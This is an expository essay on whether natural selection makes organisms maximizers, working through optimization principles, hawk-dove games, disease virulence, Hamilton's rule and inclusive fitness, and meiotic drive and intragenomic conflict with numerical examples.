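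The condition is that the environment acts in an "effectively one-dimensional and monotone" way. The environment may contain any number of variables, but a single number computed from them, a kind of overall quality, must determine which strategies can grow. Raising that number must never turn a strategy that could grow into one that can't. "Effectively" means that the rule only has to predict the sign of a strategy's growth rate correctly, and only in environments that some resident population would create.

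The function φ is this measure of quality. Since φ(E_X) = −ψ(X), each successful invasion makes the environment worse. Metz and colleagues call this a pessimization principle, or *Verelendung* (German for immiseration).

An example from Metz, Mylius and Diekmann's working paper of the same title (1996) shows both effects. Birds that survive the winter compete for a limited number of nest sites, which are assigned at random, and birds without a site drop out. Suppose there are 100 sites, half of all birds survive each winter, reproduction is clonal and each nesting bird raises three young. Then 200 birds compete for the sites each spring, and each bird on average replaces itself. A mutant that raises four young multiplies by 1.25 a year while it is rare. After it has taken over, 250 birds compete for the same 100 sites, and each again replaces itself on average. Selection maximizes the number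 of young per nest, and the birds end up in the most crowded environment that any available type could produce.

What selection maximizes also depends on whether crowding kills juveniles or adults. In another model from the working paper, animals that mature at age T have a birth rate of T − 1 as adults, so maturing later raises their birth rate but makes them more likely to die before they mature. Let the death rate without crowding be 0.25 for juveniles and 0.5 for adults. If crowding kills only adults, selection maximizes expected lifetime offspring, and the animals should mature at age 5. If crowding kills only juveniles, selection maximizes [ln(T − 1) − ln 0.5]/T instead, and they should mature at about 3.2. Even with complete knowledge of the animal's physiology, an ecologist could not tell which age was right without knowing the effects of crowding.

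The original hawk-dove game has no optimization principle. A rare hawk can invade a population of doves, and a rare dove can invade a population of hawks, so ψ would have to rank each above the other.

If animals can play hawk with any probability and mutations are small, the average probability moves steadily toward one half. But selection does not maximize closeness to one half in general, because an optimization principle has to hold under any restriction on the strategies. Suppose only two strategies are available, playing hawk with probability 0.4 and with probability 0.9. The 0.4 type is closer to one half, yet each type can invade the other and the population ends up with both.

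### Three versions of a disease

Slides by Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, also titled *When does evolution Optimise?*, show how a small change can remove the maximand. They describe an infectious disease whose strains differ in how easily they spread, β, and in the extra death rate they cause, α. S is the density of susceptible hosts and I is the density of infected ones. All hosts die at a background rate d₀, plus a rate due to crowding, whose strength is κ. A strain spreads if R, the number of new infections each infected host causes before it dies, is greater than 1.

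In the simplest version, only susceptible hosts contribute to crowding, and

R = βS/(α + d₀ + κS).

For every strain, R rises with the density of susceptible hosts, S, so S measures how good the environment is for the disease. An established strain holds S at the level where its own R is 1, which is S* = (α + d₀)/(β − κ). A strain that can persist at a lower S will displace the established one.

For example, suppose κ = d₀ = 1. A strain with β = 3 and α = 1 holds the density of susceptible hosts at 1. A strain with β = 6 and α = 2 has an R of 1.5 at that density, so it invades and lowers the density to 0.6, where the first strain's R is 0.69. Selection drives the density of susceptible hosts to the lowest level that any available strain can produce, which is equivalent to maximizing (β − κ)/(α + d₀).

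Suppose crowding instead grows with the square of S, so that κS² replaces κS. The environment still acts through one number, but an increase in the number of susceptible hosts no longer benefits every strain, because infected hosts also die faster in a crowd. With κ = 1, raising S from 1 to 2 lowers R from 1.1 to 0.88 for a strain with β = 2.2 and α + d₀ = 1, but raises R from 0.9 to about 1.13 for a strain with β = 4.5 and α + d₀ = 4. No single scale of quality can rank the two environments for both strains, so the monotone part of the condition fails and there is no optimization principle.

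If infected hosts add to crowding as much as susceptible ones do, the death rate depends on κ(S + I), and a strain's growth depends on both densities. With κ = 1 again and a host birth rate that exceeds d₀ by 10, a slow, mild strain with β = 2 and α + d₀ = 1 leaves 3.25 susceptible and 2.25 infected hosts per unit of area. A fast, deadly strain with β = 5 and α + d₀ = 9 has an R of 1.12 there, because susceptible hosts are plentiful. On its own, the deadly strain leaves only 2.56 susceptible and 1.24 infected hosts. The mild strain's infections last longer in this less crowded population, and its R is about 1.07. Each strain can invade the other, so selection cannot maximize any function of the strain.

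Metz and colleagues suspect that optimization principles appear so often in published life-history models because theorists, knowingly or not, build them into the models. *Effects of evolution on niche displacement and emergent population properties* (Rohr and Loeuille, 2022) reports results consistent with this from a standard model of competition. If a trait affects only how fast a type grows without competitors, selection maximizes both that growth rate and population size. If the trait also affects how much its bearer suffers from competition, regardless of the competitors' traits, selection maximizes only population size. If the strength of competition depends on the traits of both competitors, selection in general maximizes neither. Rohr and Loeuille judge that most traits do not meet the conditions for optimization, but they base this on biological plausibility, not on a count of measured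 traits.

### Selection toward a minimum, and toward extinction

Competition that depends on both parties can also lead a population to the worst option in its neighbourhood. Suppose birds eat seeds of various sizes, and x is how far a bird's beak departs from the best size for the commonest seeds. Without competitors, a type with beak x grows at a rate of 1 − 0.1x². Birds with the same beak compete at full strength, and a difference of d between their beaks reduces competition by a factor of e^(−d²/2). Among residents with beak x, a rare mutant with beak y then grows at the rate

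(1 − 0.1y²) − e^(−(y − x)²/2)(1 − 0.1x²).

When the residents are at x = 1, a mutant at 0.9 grows at a rate of about 0.023, while a mutant at 1.1 shrinks at about 0.017. Small mutations therefore take the population toward 0 from either side. At 0, the residents' growth rate is zero, as always, but mutants at −0.1 and 0.1 both grow at about 0.004. The most common seeds are still the best food, but every bird is now competing for them. Selection favored each step toward 0, but residents there do worse than any nearby mutant.

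Biologists call such a place an *evolutionary branching point* because the population can split there into diverging types, here with larger and smaller beaks. A split requires that each type be able to invade the other, which is impossible if an optimization principle holds. But the population may not split. Okasha describes a possibility in which mutants invade at the minimum, the landscape shifts in response, and selection drives the population back to the minimum.

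Selection can even spread traits that lead to extinction, as Rohr and Loeuille note, citing earlier theoretical work. This can happen in the hawk-dove game with the milder injury. Suppose each animal leaves 0.3 surviving offspring plus its payoff. In an all-dove population, each animal leaves 1.3 offspring, more than enough to replace itself. Hawks out-reproduce doves at every frequency and take over, but in an all-hawk population each animal leaves only 0.8 offspring, so numbers fall by a fifth every generation. Although every animal is playing its strict best response, the population dies out unless fights become rarer as the animals do.

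### Treating the others as part of the environment

Sarkar objected to formal Darwinism because under frequency dependence neither mean fitness nor, plausibly, anything closely related to it is at a maximum. The hawk-dove game confirms this for mean fitness, but that alone doesn't hurt Grafen's case, because the quantity he says is maximized belongs to individuals. The claim about related quantities is more damaging. By the theorem of Metz and colleagues, it holds for hawks and doves and for the disease in which all hosts add to crowding. It fails for the nest-site birds, because selection maximizes the number of young per nest even though each bird's success depends on its competitors. Sarkar could answer that this selection isn't frequency-dependent in his sense, since the same type wins whatever the others are like.

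Three years before Sarkar's paper, Gardner and Welch (2011), in *A formal theory of the selfish gene*, suggested a way to keep treating individuals as maximizers. Their agents were genes, but the idea carries over to organisms. They let the maximand depend on the agent's own phenotype and on a "context parameter", which lists the phenotypes of everyone in the population. No agent controls the list, so it counts as part of the agent's circumstances. A phenotype is optimal if no feasible alternative would score higher in the population as it stands. Versions of Grafen's links still hold with this maximand.

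In the original hawk-dove game, playing hawk is then optimal when a tenth of the population are hawks, playing dove is optimal when nine tenths are, and both are optimal when half are. The individual can therefore still be a maximizer, in the sense of playing a best response to what others do. This sense is not contrived. As Okasha points out, fitness always depends on the environment, and other animals are part of any animal's environment. It also covers much of what behavioural ecologists do with game theory, because everyone plays a best response at an evolutionarily stable strategy.

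When the maximand includes the population's composition, it is no longer fixed, and the ranking of phenotypes changes as the population evolves. An ecologist therefore can't rank the feasible phenotypes once and expect the top one to win, as an optimization principle would allow. The ecologist has to find a composition in which everyone's phenotype is a best response to that composition, and then show that selection leads there. Gardner and Welch leave this to future work, saying that a game-theoretic version would have to spell out how the context depends on the other agents' strategies.

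Selection doesn't always lead individuals to play best responses. Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats, and each colour goes with a different mating strategy. According to Okasha, orange males beat blue ones, blue beat yellow and yellow beat orange. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively found that the frequencies of the three rise and fall in turn, so at any time some males are not playing a best response. The birds at the branching point aren't either, although selection brought them there. Okasha says that nobody knows how often real populations fail to settle at a stable equilibrium. For the same reason, Okasha and Paternotte had earlier doubted that the picture of the individual as a maximizing agent would extend to games.

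Bourrat tries to recover a fixed target for selection by looking at a larger scale. Within one local population, a trait's fitness depends on its neighbours, but he argues that this dependence largely averages out across many populations, so selection can again produce steady improvement. This may help explain why complex structures such as eyes evolve. But Bourrat measures improvement by mean fitness, which he admits is an imperfect guide to how well individuals are adapted. Even if mean fitness rises across many populations, whether a particular finch should fight for its nesting cavity still depends on how many of its neighbours would fight back.

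## Do organisms maximize inclusive fitness when relatives interact?

In the hawk-dove game, animals meet at random, so those that carry an allele are no more likely than others to face an opponent that carries it. Relatives, however, share alleles and often live together. An allele that changes how an animal treats its sister may also change how the sister treats the animal, and help given to the sister can spread the allele through her offspring. The number of its own offspring cannot explain why a sterile termite worker helps its colony.

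### Hamilton's rule

W. D. Hamilton worked out the consequences in 1964. Lehmann and Rousset present a simple version of his model in which each individual carries one copy of each gene, and some carry an allele that makes them help a neighbour. Helping lowers the helper's fecundity (its number of offspring) by C and raises the neighbour's by B, on a scale where the baseline is 1.

If the allele has frequency p in a large population, a carrier's neighbour also has it with probability R + (1 − R)p, while a non-carrier's neighbour has it with probability (1 − R)p. R is relatedness, which is ½ for full siblings, ¼ for half-siblings and ⅛ for cousins. The expected fecundities are

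carriers: 1 − C + [R + (1 − R)p]B

non-carriers: 1 + (1 − R)pB.

The difference is RB − C, whatever p is. The allele spreads if RB > C, which biologists call Hamilton's rule. For example, if helping lowers the helper's fecundity by 0.1 and raises a full sibling's by 0.3, and a fifth of the population carries the allele, carriers have a fecundity of 1.08 and non-carriers 1.03.

Hamilton also found a way to credit each individual with the effects it causes instead of the effects it receives. An individual's inclusive fitness is its number of offspring, minus the effects of others' behaviour on that number, plus its own effects on the offspring numbers of others, each weighted by relatedness. Suppose a bird that could raise four young alone gives up one so that its sister can raise three more, and the sister does the same in return. The bird raises six young, but the three due to its sister's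 help are excluded, so its inclusive fitness is 4 − 1 + ½ × 3 = 4.5.

Hamilton proved that selection raises the average inclusive fitness of a population, and inferred that organisms should behave as if they were maximizing it. Lehmann and Rousset show that his proof, like Fisher's theorem, covers only part of the change. For example, an allele might raise its carrier's fecundity by 0.1 but lower a neighbour's by 0.3, with a relatedness of 0.2 between them. A carrier's inclusive fitness is then 1 + 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 1.04, so the allele spreads and average inclusive fitness rises. But once everyone has the allele, everyone also has a harmful neighbour, so fecundity has dropped from 1 to 1 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.8.

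### When effects simply add up

As with Fisher's theorem, a result about averages doesn't show whether each individual does the best it can. Grafen addressed that question in 2006 by extending his four links between gene frequencies and optimization to interactions between relatives. He concluded that individuals act as if maximizing their inclusive fitness if the effects of others on an individual's fitness are additive.

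Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, explain what this condition requires. If help is worth b extra offspring, it must be worth b to every recipient, however many offspring the recipient already has and whatever else the recipient or anyone else does. (This is different from additive gene action, which concerns how two alleles combine within one individual.) An individual that helps by an amount z, and whose neighbour helps by z′, then has a fecundity of

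baseline − c(z) + b(z′).

A mutant that helps slightly more pays the extra cost and gains R times the extra benefit, because that is how much more often its neighbour helps more too. Selection therefore stops where no small change in z would increase

−c(z) + R·b(z).

Suppose an amount of help z has cost z² and benefit z, and relatedness is ½. The maximand is −z² + z/2, which is highest at z = 0.25. It doesn't include the neighbours' behaviour, so 0.25 is best whatever they do. With additivity, then, the best phenotype doesn't change as the population evolves, as it did under frequency dependence. The population still isn't as productive as possible, since fecundity would be higher if everyone helped by 0.5.

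Lehmann and Rousset accept this maximand but not Grafen's argument for it. They read him as calculating what happens when a single individual changes its behaviour for one generation. But an allele that changes behaviour also does so in relatives who carry it, and they argue that a calculation that omits this cannot show whether a mutant will spread. In *When Do Individuals Maximize Their Inclusive Fitness?*, Lehmann and Rousset (2020) repeat that Grafen had not strictly proved his conclusion. They add that it follows from their own analysis, so the two sides agree about the additive case.

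### Self-sacrifice

Lehmann and Rousset's 2014 example of a non-additive interaction is an altruism model in which z is the probability that an individual sacrifices itself. An individual's fecundity is

(1 − z)(1 + az′),

where z′ is its neighbour's probability of self-sacrifice and a is the value of a neighbour's sacrifice to a survivor. The effects multiply because an individual that has sacrificed itself cannot use any help it receives.

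Let a = 5 and R = ½. A slight increase in z lowers an individual's own fecundity by 1 + 5z per unit, since an individual that receives more help has more to lose. It raises the neighbour's fecundity by 5(1 − z) per unit, since a neighbour that is more likely to have sacrificed itself is less likely to benefit. Selection favours more sacrifice as long as ½ × 5(1 − z) is greater than 1 + 5z, which holds until z reaches 0.2. Fecundity is then 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The population's fecundity would be highest at z = 0.4, where it is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.

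A maximand exists here too. Dividing a mutant's advantage per unit of z by the population's fecundity gives

S(z) = [Ra(1 − z) − (1 + az)] / [(1 − z)(1 + az)] = Ra/(1 + az) − 1/(1 − z),

and integrating this gives

φ(z) = R·log(1 + az) + log(1 − z).

Lehmann and Rousset print a minus sign before the second logarithm, but the function would then rise until z = 1, which contradicts the equilibrium they derive from it, z = (aR − 1)/[a(1 + R)]. With a = 5 and R = ½, φ is 0 at z = 0, about 0.12 at z = 0.2 and about 0.04 at z = 0.4.

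If small mutations replace one another, selection moves the population up φ until it reaches 0.2. An individual at 0.2 therefore behaves as if it were maximizing φ. But φ isn't fecundity or inclusive fitness, and neither logarithm corresponds to anyone's births or survival. A biologist would have to find the equilibrium by other means and then construct φ to fit it. Lehmann and Rousset conclude that describing individuals as maximizers is formally correct in such cases but unattractive, and they consider non-additive effects the norm in social life.

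### Neighbours who are also competitors

In many species, the young don't move far, so individuals have relatives nearby. *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?* (Lehmann, Alger and Weibull, 2015) models this with an infinite number of patches, each holding the same number of breeding adults. The adults interact and produce young, some of the young move to other patches, and the young on each patch compete to replace the adults that have died. A strategy is uninvadable if every mutant that arises eventually dies out.

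A mutant's descendants may share a patch for many generations, so offspring numbers in one generation don't determine whether the mutant spreads. An uninvadable strategy maximizes the average fitness of the members of such a local lineage over the lineage's whole existence. Lehmann and colleagues asked whether one could replace this average with a quantity for each individual to maximize. If each individual chose its best response according to that quantity, the resulting equilibria would have to be exactly the uninvadable strategies.

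They first tried the textbook goal, which is an individual's own fitness plus each neighbour's fitness weighted by relatedness. This goal gives the right candidate strategies, because a slight change to an uninvadable strategy has no first-order effect on either the goal or a mutant's success. But the first-order effect is also zero at a minimum, so this doesn't show that an uninvadable strategy maximizes the goal.

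Their counterexample has two adults per patch. An adult that makes effort x while its neighbour makes effort y has a fecundity proportional to

1 + αx − βxy − γx²,

a formula that resembles the profit of one of two competing firms. With α = 1, β = 2, γ = 0.01 and little movement between patches, mutants cannot invade the equilibrium effort, yet it isn't a best response under the textbook goal. With α = 1, β = −1, γ = 0.5 and little movement, it is a best response, but mutants can invade. The textbook goal considers a change in one adult's effort while the other's stays fixed. A mutant allele changes both efforts when both adults carry it, and the xy term then alters the result.

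A second goal allows for this by averaging an individual's fitness over hypothetical cases in which some of its neighbours use the same strategy, weighted by how often neighbours belong to the same lineage. This goal works in the two-adult example, but it can fail when a strategy affects relatedness itself, as when a lineage that breeds well locally fills its patch with relatives. How many relatives an individual lives among then depends on what its ancestors did, and its own choices can't change that.

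If selection is weak, mutants hardly affect who lives with whom, and a third goal works for every kind of interaction. With two adults per patch it is

(1 − λ)(1 − r)·π(x, y) + (1 − λ)r·π(x, x) + λ(1 − r)·[π(x, y) − π(y, x)].

Here π(x, y) is the payoff from using strategy x when the neighbour uses y, r is relatedness, and λ, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how strongly neighbours compete locally. The first term is the individual's own payoff. The second is the payoff each would get if both behaved alike, which Lehmann and colleagues compare to Kantian morality. The third is how much the individual's payoff exceeds its neighbour's. The result covers traits that affect fecundity or survival, but not those that affect how far the young move.

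Local competition can cancel the advantage of helping relatives. Suppose the self-sacrifice formula with a = 5 gives the payoffs, one adult per patch dies at a time, and half of the young leave. Then r is ⅓ and λ is 1/7. A relatedness of ⅓ would by itself support self-sacrifice with probability 0.1. But a neighbour's extra young compete for the same places as the individual's own, so the formula for the goal gives a small gain to the neighbour only a fifth of the weight of an equal gain to the individual. With a = 5, this weight is just too small for any self-sacrifice to evolve.

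If siblings interact and then all leave to mix with the rest of the population, a single round of reproduction determines their relatedness, and r·π(x, x) + (1 − r)·π(x, y) works as a goal however strong selection is. When individuals have no relatives nearby and there is no local competition, this goal reduces to an individual's own payoff, and individuals play best responses in the ordinary sense.

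### Whose inclusive fitness?

Lehmann and Rousset's 2020 paper extends the analysis to populations with different classes of individual, such as queens and workers. They find that an uninvadable trait maximizes inclusive fitness for each class of actor, whether selection is weak or strong. In their model of a termite-like insect, a worker's trait affects how many young its parents raise. The worker does not reproduce, but its inclusive fitness changes with every extra sibling its work makes possible.

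However, this inclusive fitness is that of the *average* carrier of an allele in a given class. It depends on how often carriers are in each class and how often those around them carry the allele. Both frequencies depend on earlier generations, and one worker could behave differently today without changing either. Lehmann and Rousset conclude that, in general, one cannot treat individuals as independent agents who each maximize their own inclusive fitness.

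But when selection is weak, a mutant barely changes these frequencies, so one can take them from the existing population and treat them as fixed. Each individual then appears to maximize its own inclusive fitness, given what the others do, and a field biologist can apply the idea without knowing anyone's genotype. Lehmann and Rousset regard this as a formal justification for common practice in behavioural ecology. They point out that Newton's mechanics is also an approximation, and engineers used it to land people on the moon.

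Besides assuming weak selection, the justification applies only to populations already at or near an uninvadable state, and it doesn't show that populations get there. The model also excludes cases where individuals with two different alleles have a more extreme trait than those with two identical ones, so the sickle-cell equilibrium, where the fittest people carry two different alleles, remains a problem.

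In 2014 Andrew Bourke reviewed field studies that had estimated RB − C for social behaviour and found only a weak tendency for it to be positive. Lehmann and Rousset argue that this should not count against Hamilton's theory, because RB − C should be close to zero at equilibrium. In the self-sacrifice model at z = 0.2, a little more sacrifice costs 2 per unit and brings the neighbour 4, which is worth 2 at a relatedness of ½, so RB − C is zero. Lehmann and Rousset recommend looking at RB alone, which shows how much relatedness contributes to selection. Their argument explains Bourke's result, but values near zero would be weak evidence for the theory, since they could have other causes.

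### Is additivity close enough?

In 2016, Okasha and the philosopher Johannes Martens used simple two-player games to ask when a rational actor trying to maximize inclusive fitness would do what selection favours. Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, calls this a local approach, because it starts from a case where we know what individuals maximize and checks whether they still maximize it when the game changes. The actor's choices match what selection favours when payoffs are additive, but the match can fail when the players' actions have synergistic effects.

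Suppose two siblings can each hunt or stay at home. Hunting reduces the hunter's offspring by one and gives its sibling 1.5 more. If both hunt, each also gets one extra offspring. If everyone else stays at home, an individual that hunts loses 1 and gives its sibling 1.5, which counts as 0.75 at a relatedness of ½. A rational actor who weights the sibling's offspring by relatedness will therefore stay at home. But an allele that makes every carrier hunt will spread. Half of the time, a rare carrier's sibling hunts too, and the carrier gains 1.5. The other half of the time it loses 1, so on average it gains 0.25.

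According to Levin and Grafen, Okasha and Martens concluded that a different payoff, which Grafen proposed in 1979, fits such games better. It is the same as the goal that works for siblings who later disperse. An actor using this payoff reasons as if its sibling will make the same choice with probability r. Hunting when everyone else stays at home is then worth 0.25, which agrees with the allele's success.

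Levin and Grafen object that this is just expected offspring number renamed, and that it depends on the genotypes of an individual's partners, which the individual cannot adjust. They argue that an animal can look designed to maximize something only if its behaviour controls that thing. Paternotte doubts that we can say in advance what an evolved agent could "really" care about, so he thinks it is hard to reject a maximand as unrealistic. He also uses Okasha and Martens's method to argue that no single function is likely to work for all games.

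Levin and Grafen have a more practical argument about fieldwork. A biologist can estimate costs and benefits by comparing the offspring numbers of helpers, recipients and bystanders, and then apply Hamilton's rule. Counting only the helpers' offspring would be misleading, because helpers always have fewer offspring than they would have had without helping. To find out whether an allele for helping is spreading, the biologist would also have to count the offspring of carriers who received help but never had occasion to give any, and could identify those carriers only by genotyping.

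Some theorists avoid the additivity assumption by defining B and C as regression coefficients, which measure how fitness varies with an individual's genes and those of its neighbours. Hamilton's rule then always gives the right direction of selection. Levin and Grafen agree this is a theoretical advance, but the coefficients no longer represent simple gains and losses of offspring, and measuring them usually requires genetic data.

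Their main defence of the simple rule is that effects add up almost exactly when genetic differences rarely show in behaviour. In the self-sacrifice model, Hamilton's rule with R = ½, B = 5 and C = 1 favours sacrifice in a population where no individual sacrifices itself. But an allele that made every carrier sacrifice itself would disappear at once, because no carrier would be left to benefit. An allele that had this effect in only 1% of carriers would have a fecundity of about 1.015, compared with 1 for the residents. This is close to what the rule predicts, because two carriers hardly ever sacrifice themselves on the same occasion.

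Levin and Grafen expect populations near equilibrium to contain mostly this kind of variation. They advise field biologists to watch for relatives that do the same unusual thing at the same time, and they think problems are most likely in bacteria, where a single gene may control a whole behaviour. They also concede that biologists usually assume that organisms maximize inclusive fitness and test other hypotheses on that basis. The success of those tests indirectly supports the approximation, but it doesn't measure how large the errors are.

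### A different definition

Fromhage and Jennions (2019), in *The Strategic Reference Gene*, argue that the problem is Hamilton's definition. He subtracted the offspring that an individual owes to others' help, which makes sense only if one can separate them from the offspring it owes to its own efforts. Suppose a breeding bird can raise no young alone but raises four with its sister's help. By Hamilton's definition, the breeder scores 0 and the helper scores ½ × 4 = 2, so helping would seem better than breeding.

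Fromhage and Jennions propose counting all of an individual's own offspring, plus its effects on its relatives' offspring weighted by relatedness. The breeder then scores 4 and the helper 2. Textbooks often define inclusive fitness this way, but theorists have long called it a mistake because it counts some help twice, once for the giver and once for the receiver. Fromhage and Jennions avoid the double counting by changing one individual's behaviour, holding everyone else's fixed, and comparing that individual's scores before and after the change.

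Fromhage and Jennions justify the new measure by imagining a rare "reference gene" that almost never has any effect. When it affects one individual, that individual's relatives almost certainly behave as before, so the gene spreads if the change raises the individual's score on the measure. If mutations with such rare effects can arise, a population whose members do not maximize the measure cannot be stable. For example, an allele that always causes self-sacrifice cannot invade a population that never practises it, but an allele that causes it in 1% of carriers can. In their simulations, individuals came closer to maximizing the measure when more alleles or more genes could affect the trait.

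The new measure ranks behaviours in the same order as the textbook goal that Lehmann and colleagues tested, because the two differ only by an amount that the individual can't affect. The argument answers one of their counterexamples, in which the uninvadable effort is not a best response. That effort is uninvadable only because the model leaves out mutants that change their effort on rare occasions. The argument doesn't answer the other counterexample, in which a best response can be invaded. Fromhage and Jennions accept that maximizing their measure is necessary for stability but not sufficient. The siblings who all stay at home are maximizing it, but an allele that makes every carrier hunt can still invade.

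## What happens when genes, individuals and groups are selected in different directions?

Inclusive fitness can explain why an animal helps its sister even when it has fewer offspring as a result, but it treats the animal as a unit, on the assumption that a behaviour that spreads one of the animal's genes also spreads the others. Some genes, however, spread in ways that harm the rest of the genome. Selection then pulls the animal's traits in different directions, so there may be no single quantity that the whole animal appears to maximize.

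### A gene that spreads while killing some of its carriers

A meiotic driver is an allele that gets into more than the usual half of the eggs or sperm of a parent with one copy.

Suppose a driver is harmless in a single copy but kills any embryo that has two. Mating is random, and a parent with one copy passes it to a share k of its offspring. If the driver makes up a fraction q of all eggs and sperm, then q² of the embryos have two copies and die, 2q(1 − q) have one copy, and the rest have none. A fraction 1 − q² survives. Only the survivors with one copy carry the driver, and it gets into a share k of their eggs and sperm, so its new frequency is

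q′ = 2q(1 − q)k / (1 − q²) = 2kq/(1 + q).

The frequency stops changing when 1 + q = 2k, which gives q = 2k − 1.

Under fair meiosis, k is 0.5 and the equilibrium frequency is zero, so selection removes the allele. If k is 0.75, a rare driver's frequency grows by almost half each generation and settles at 0.5, where a quarter of all embryos die. A stronger driver kills more embryos, 81% of them when k is 0.95.

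The driver spreads without helping the animals that carry it. At the equilibrium for k = 0.75, a carrier loses three eighths of its embryos, because three quarters of its own eggs or sperm contain the driver, as do half of those they fuse with. With fair meiosis, it would lose a quarter. A carrier that maximized its number of surviving offspring would therefore have fair meiosis.

The model breaks Grafen's assumption of fair meiosis, which he needed to remove the correction term from the Price equation. At equilibrium, the covariance between an embryo's fitness and its share of driver alleles is −0.125, because embryos with two copies never reproduce. By Grafen's link between covariance and allele frequency, the driver would fall from 0.5 to 0.33 in one generation. But half of the embryos carry one copy, and the driver's share of the alleles they pass on is 0.25 higher than under fair meiosis.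 This makes the correction term 0.125, which exactly cancels the covariance.

### The t haplotype of house mice

House mice have a driver of this kind, a block of linked genes on chromosome 17 called the t haplotype. According to *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, a 2026 review, a male with one copy passes it to 90–100% of his offspring. Genes in the block appear to disrupt a protein that controls how the sperm's tail beats. Sperm that carry the block also make a resistant version of the protein, so they swim better than the others. Five inversions, which are reversed stretches of chromosome, stop recombination from breaking up the block. The block has accumulated mutations that kill or sterilize mice with two copies.

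*Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* (2013) reports that the average litter fell from seven pups to four when a carrier mated with another carrier instead of a non-carrier. Scars in the uterus showed that the missing pups had died before birth. This loss is close to what one would expect, because the father passes the block to at least 90% of his offspring and the mother to half, so at least 45% of the embryos should have two copies.

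Female carriers pass the block to half their offspring, according to *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element in a Wild House Mouse Population* (2011), so to fit mice the worked model must limit drive to males. The equilibrium share of carriers among adults is then 1 − √((1 − k)/k). If k is 0.9, two thirds of adult mice should be carriers. The actual share is between zero and about 30%, according to the 2026 review, so something besides embryo deaths must be keeping the t haplotype below the predicted level. One candidate is polyandry, in which a female mates with several males. A male carrier disables many of his own sperm, which puts him at a disadvantage when they compete with another male's.

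### Conflict without drive

Drivers are an extreme case of conflict between genes in the same body. Gardner and Ubeda (2017), in *The meaning of intragenomic conflict*, define this conflict by asking which value of a trait would maximize a gene's inclusive fitness if that gene had complete control over the trait. Two genes are in conflict if the answers for them differ.

They illustrate the possible causes with a male mammal's X chromosome, which he gets from his mother and passes only to his daughters. His autosomes (the non-sex chromosomes) come from both parents and go to both sons and daughters. Suppose an action costs C and brings a benefit B.

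| The male's action | Autosomal genes gain if C/B is below | X-linked genes gain if C/B is below | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping siblings who share only his mother | 1/4 | 1/2 | His X certainly came from the shared parent |
| Caring for his daughters | 1/2 | 1 | Every daughter receives his X |
| Growing an ornament that is costly to both sexes but attracts mates only for males | 1/2 | 1/3 | Two thirds of all X chromosomes are in females |

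Gardner and Ubeda call these origin, destination and situation conflicts. Meiotic drive is a destination conflict, since the driver and its rival allele have different chances of reaching a given offspring. Grafen's account of conflict assumes fair inheritance and therefore leaves out drivers, an omission that Gardner and Ubeda criticize.

Fair meiosis doesn't remove every conflict, however. Consider an autosomal gene in an animal whose siblings all have different fathers. A copy inherited from the mother has a relatedness of ½ to those siblings, and a copy inherited from the father has a relatedness of zero. Some genes are "imprinted", meaning their activity depends on which parent they came from, so selection can act differently on the two copies. Suppose the animal can give up one offspring so that a sibling has three more. Weighted by relatedness, the sibling's extra offspring count as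 1.5 for the maternal copy and zero for the paternal copy. For the animal as a whole, whose relatedness to the sibling is ¼, they count as 0.75, which is less than the one offspring it gives up.

Such a conflict need not make the animal behave suboptimally. Gardner and Ubeda point out that averaging the two copies' values gives exactly the individual's optimum, though the trait departs from it if one side wins. Their method identifies the conflicts but doesn't show which side wins, because it assumes that each gene in turn has full control of the trait, and no real gene does.

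### The parliament of genes

The biologist Egbert Leigh suggested in 1971 that most of an animal's genes usually prevail over a gene that benefits itself by distorting the animal's traits. Such a gene harms nearly all the others, so mutations that suppress it can arise almost anywhere in the genome and spread. Leigh compared the genome to a parliament in which a "commonwealth" outvotes a small "cabal".

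Scott and West (2019) modelled this in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*. In their model, a distorting allele shifts a trait away from the individual's optimum. This lowers the fitness of all its carriers but gets the allele into more than half of the offspring of carriers with one copy. For example, suppose carriers have 80 offspring for every 100 that others have, and carriers with one copy pass the distorter to 75% of them. Then 60 offspring inherit the distorter, compared with the 50 that would inherit a given copy of the ordinary allele from a non-carrier. The distorter therefore spreads until every individual has two copies. By then it has lost its transmission advantage, and everyone's fitness is a fifth lower than before.

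Now suppose a mutation elsewhere in the genome switches the distorter off but reduces fitness by 5%. Individuals with this suppressor have a fitness of 0.95 in a population at 0.8, so it spreads. The distorter then loses its transmission advantage, but suppression still reduces its carriers' fitness, so selection removes it. In the model, a suppressor can invade whenever it reduces fitness less than the distortion does. Any distorter that escapes suppression must therefore do less harm than suppression would. Selection among distorters also tends to favour stronger ones, up to a point, which often makes them harmful enough for suppressors to spread.

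Suppressors take time to arise, and new distorters may appear in the meantime. Scott and West estimate the average distortion over the long run as

D × θ/(1 − θ) × (m_D/m_S),

where D is the effect of an unsuppressed distorter, θ is the fraction of genes that would gain from the distortion, and m_D and m_S are the rates at which a gene produces new distorters and new suppressors. The size of the genome and its overall mutation rate cancel out. In human females, the genes that would gain from a female-biased sex ratio make up about 4% of the genome. If the two rates are equal, the average distortion is about 4% of D.

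The estimate depends heavily on the ratio of the two rates. The average would be 42% of D if new distorters arose ten times as easily as suppressors. Scott and West expect sophisticated distorters to arise rarely and suppression to reduce fitness only slightly. One well-studied suppressor in fruit flies destroys the distorter's RNA, which they think probably has almost no effect on the fly's fitness. These are reasonable guesses, but nobody has measured these fitness effects and rates across many species.

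The best evidence comes from fruit flies in which a driver on the X chromosome kills sperm that carry a Y, so that males have mostly daughters. Biologists have found suppressors in most species with such drivers. Wild populations of *Drosophila simulans* with stronger distortion tend to have stronger suppression, and suppression has evolved in the laboratory in two species. Crosses between species can produce very uneven sex ratios, apparently because they separate hidden drivers from the genes that suppress them. This evidence fits the model well, but it concerns a single trait.

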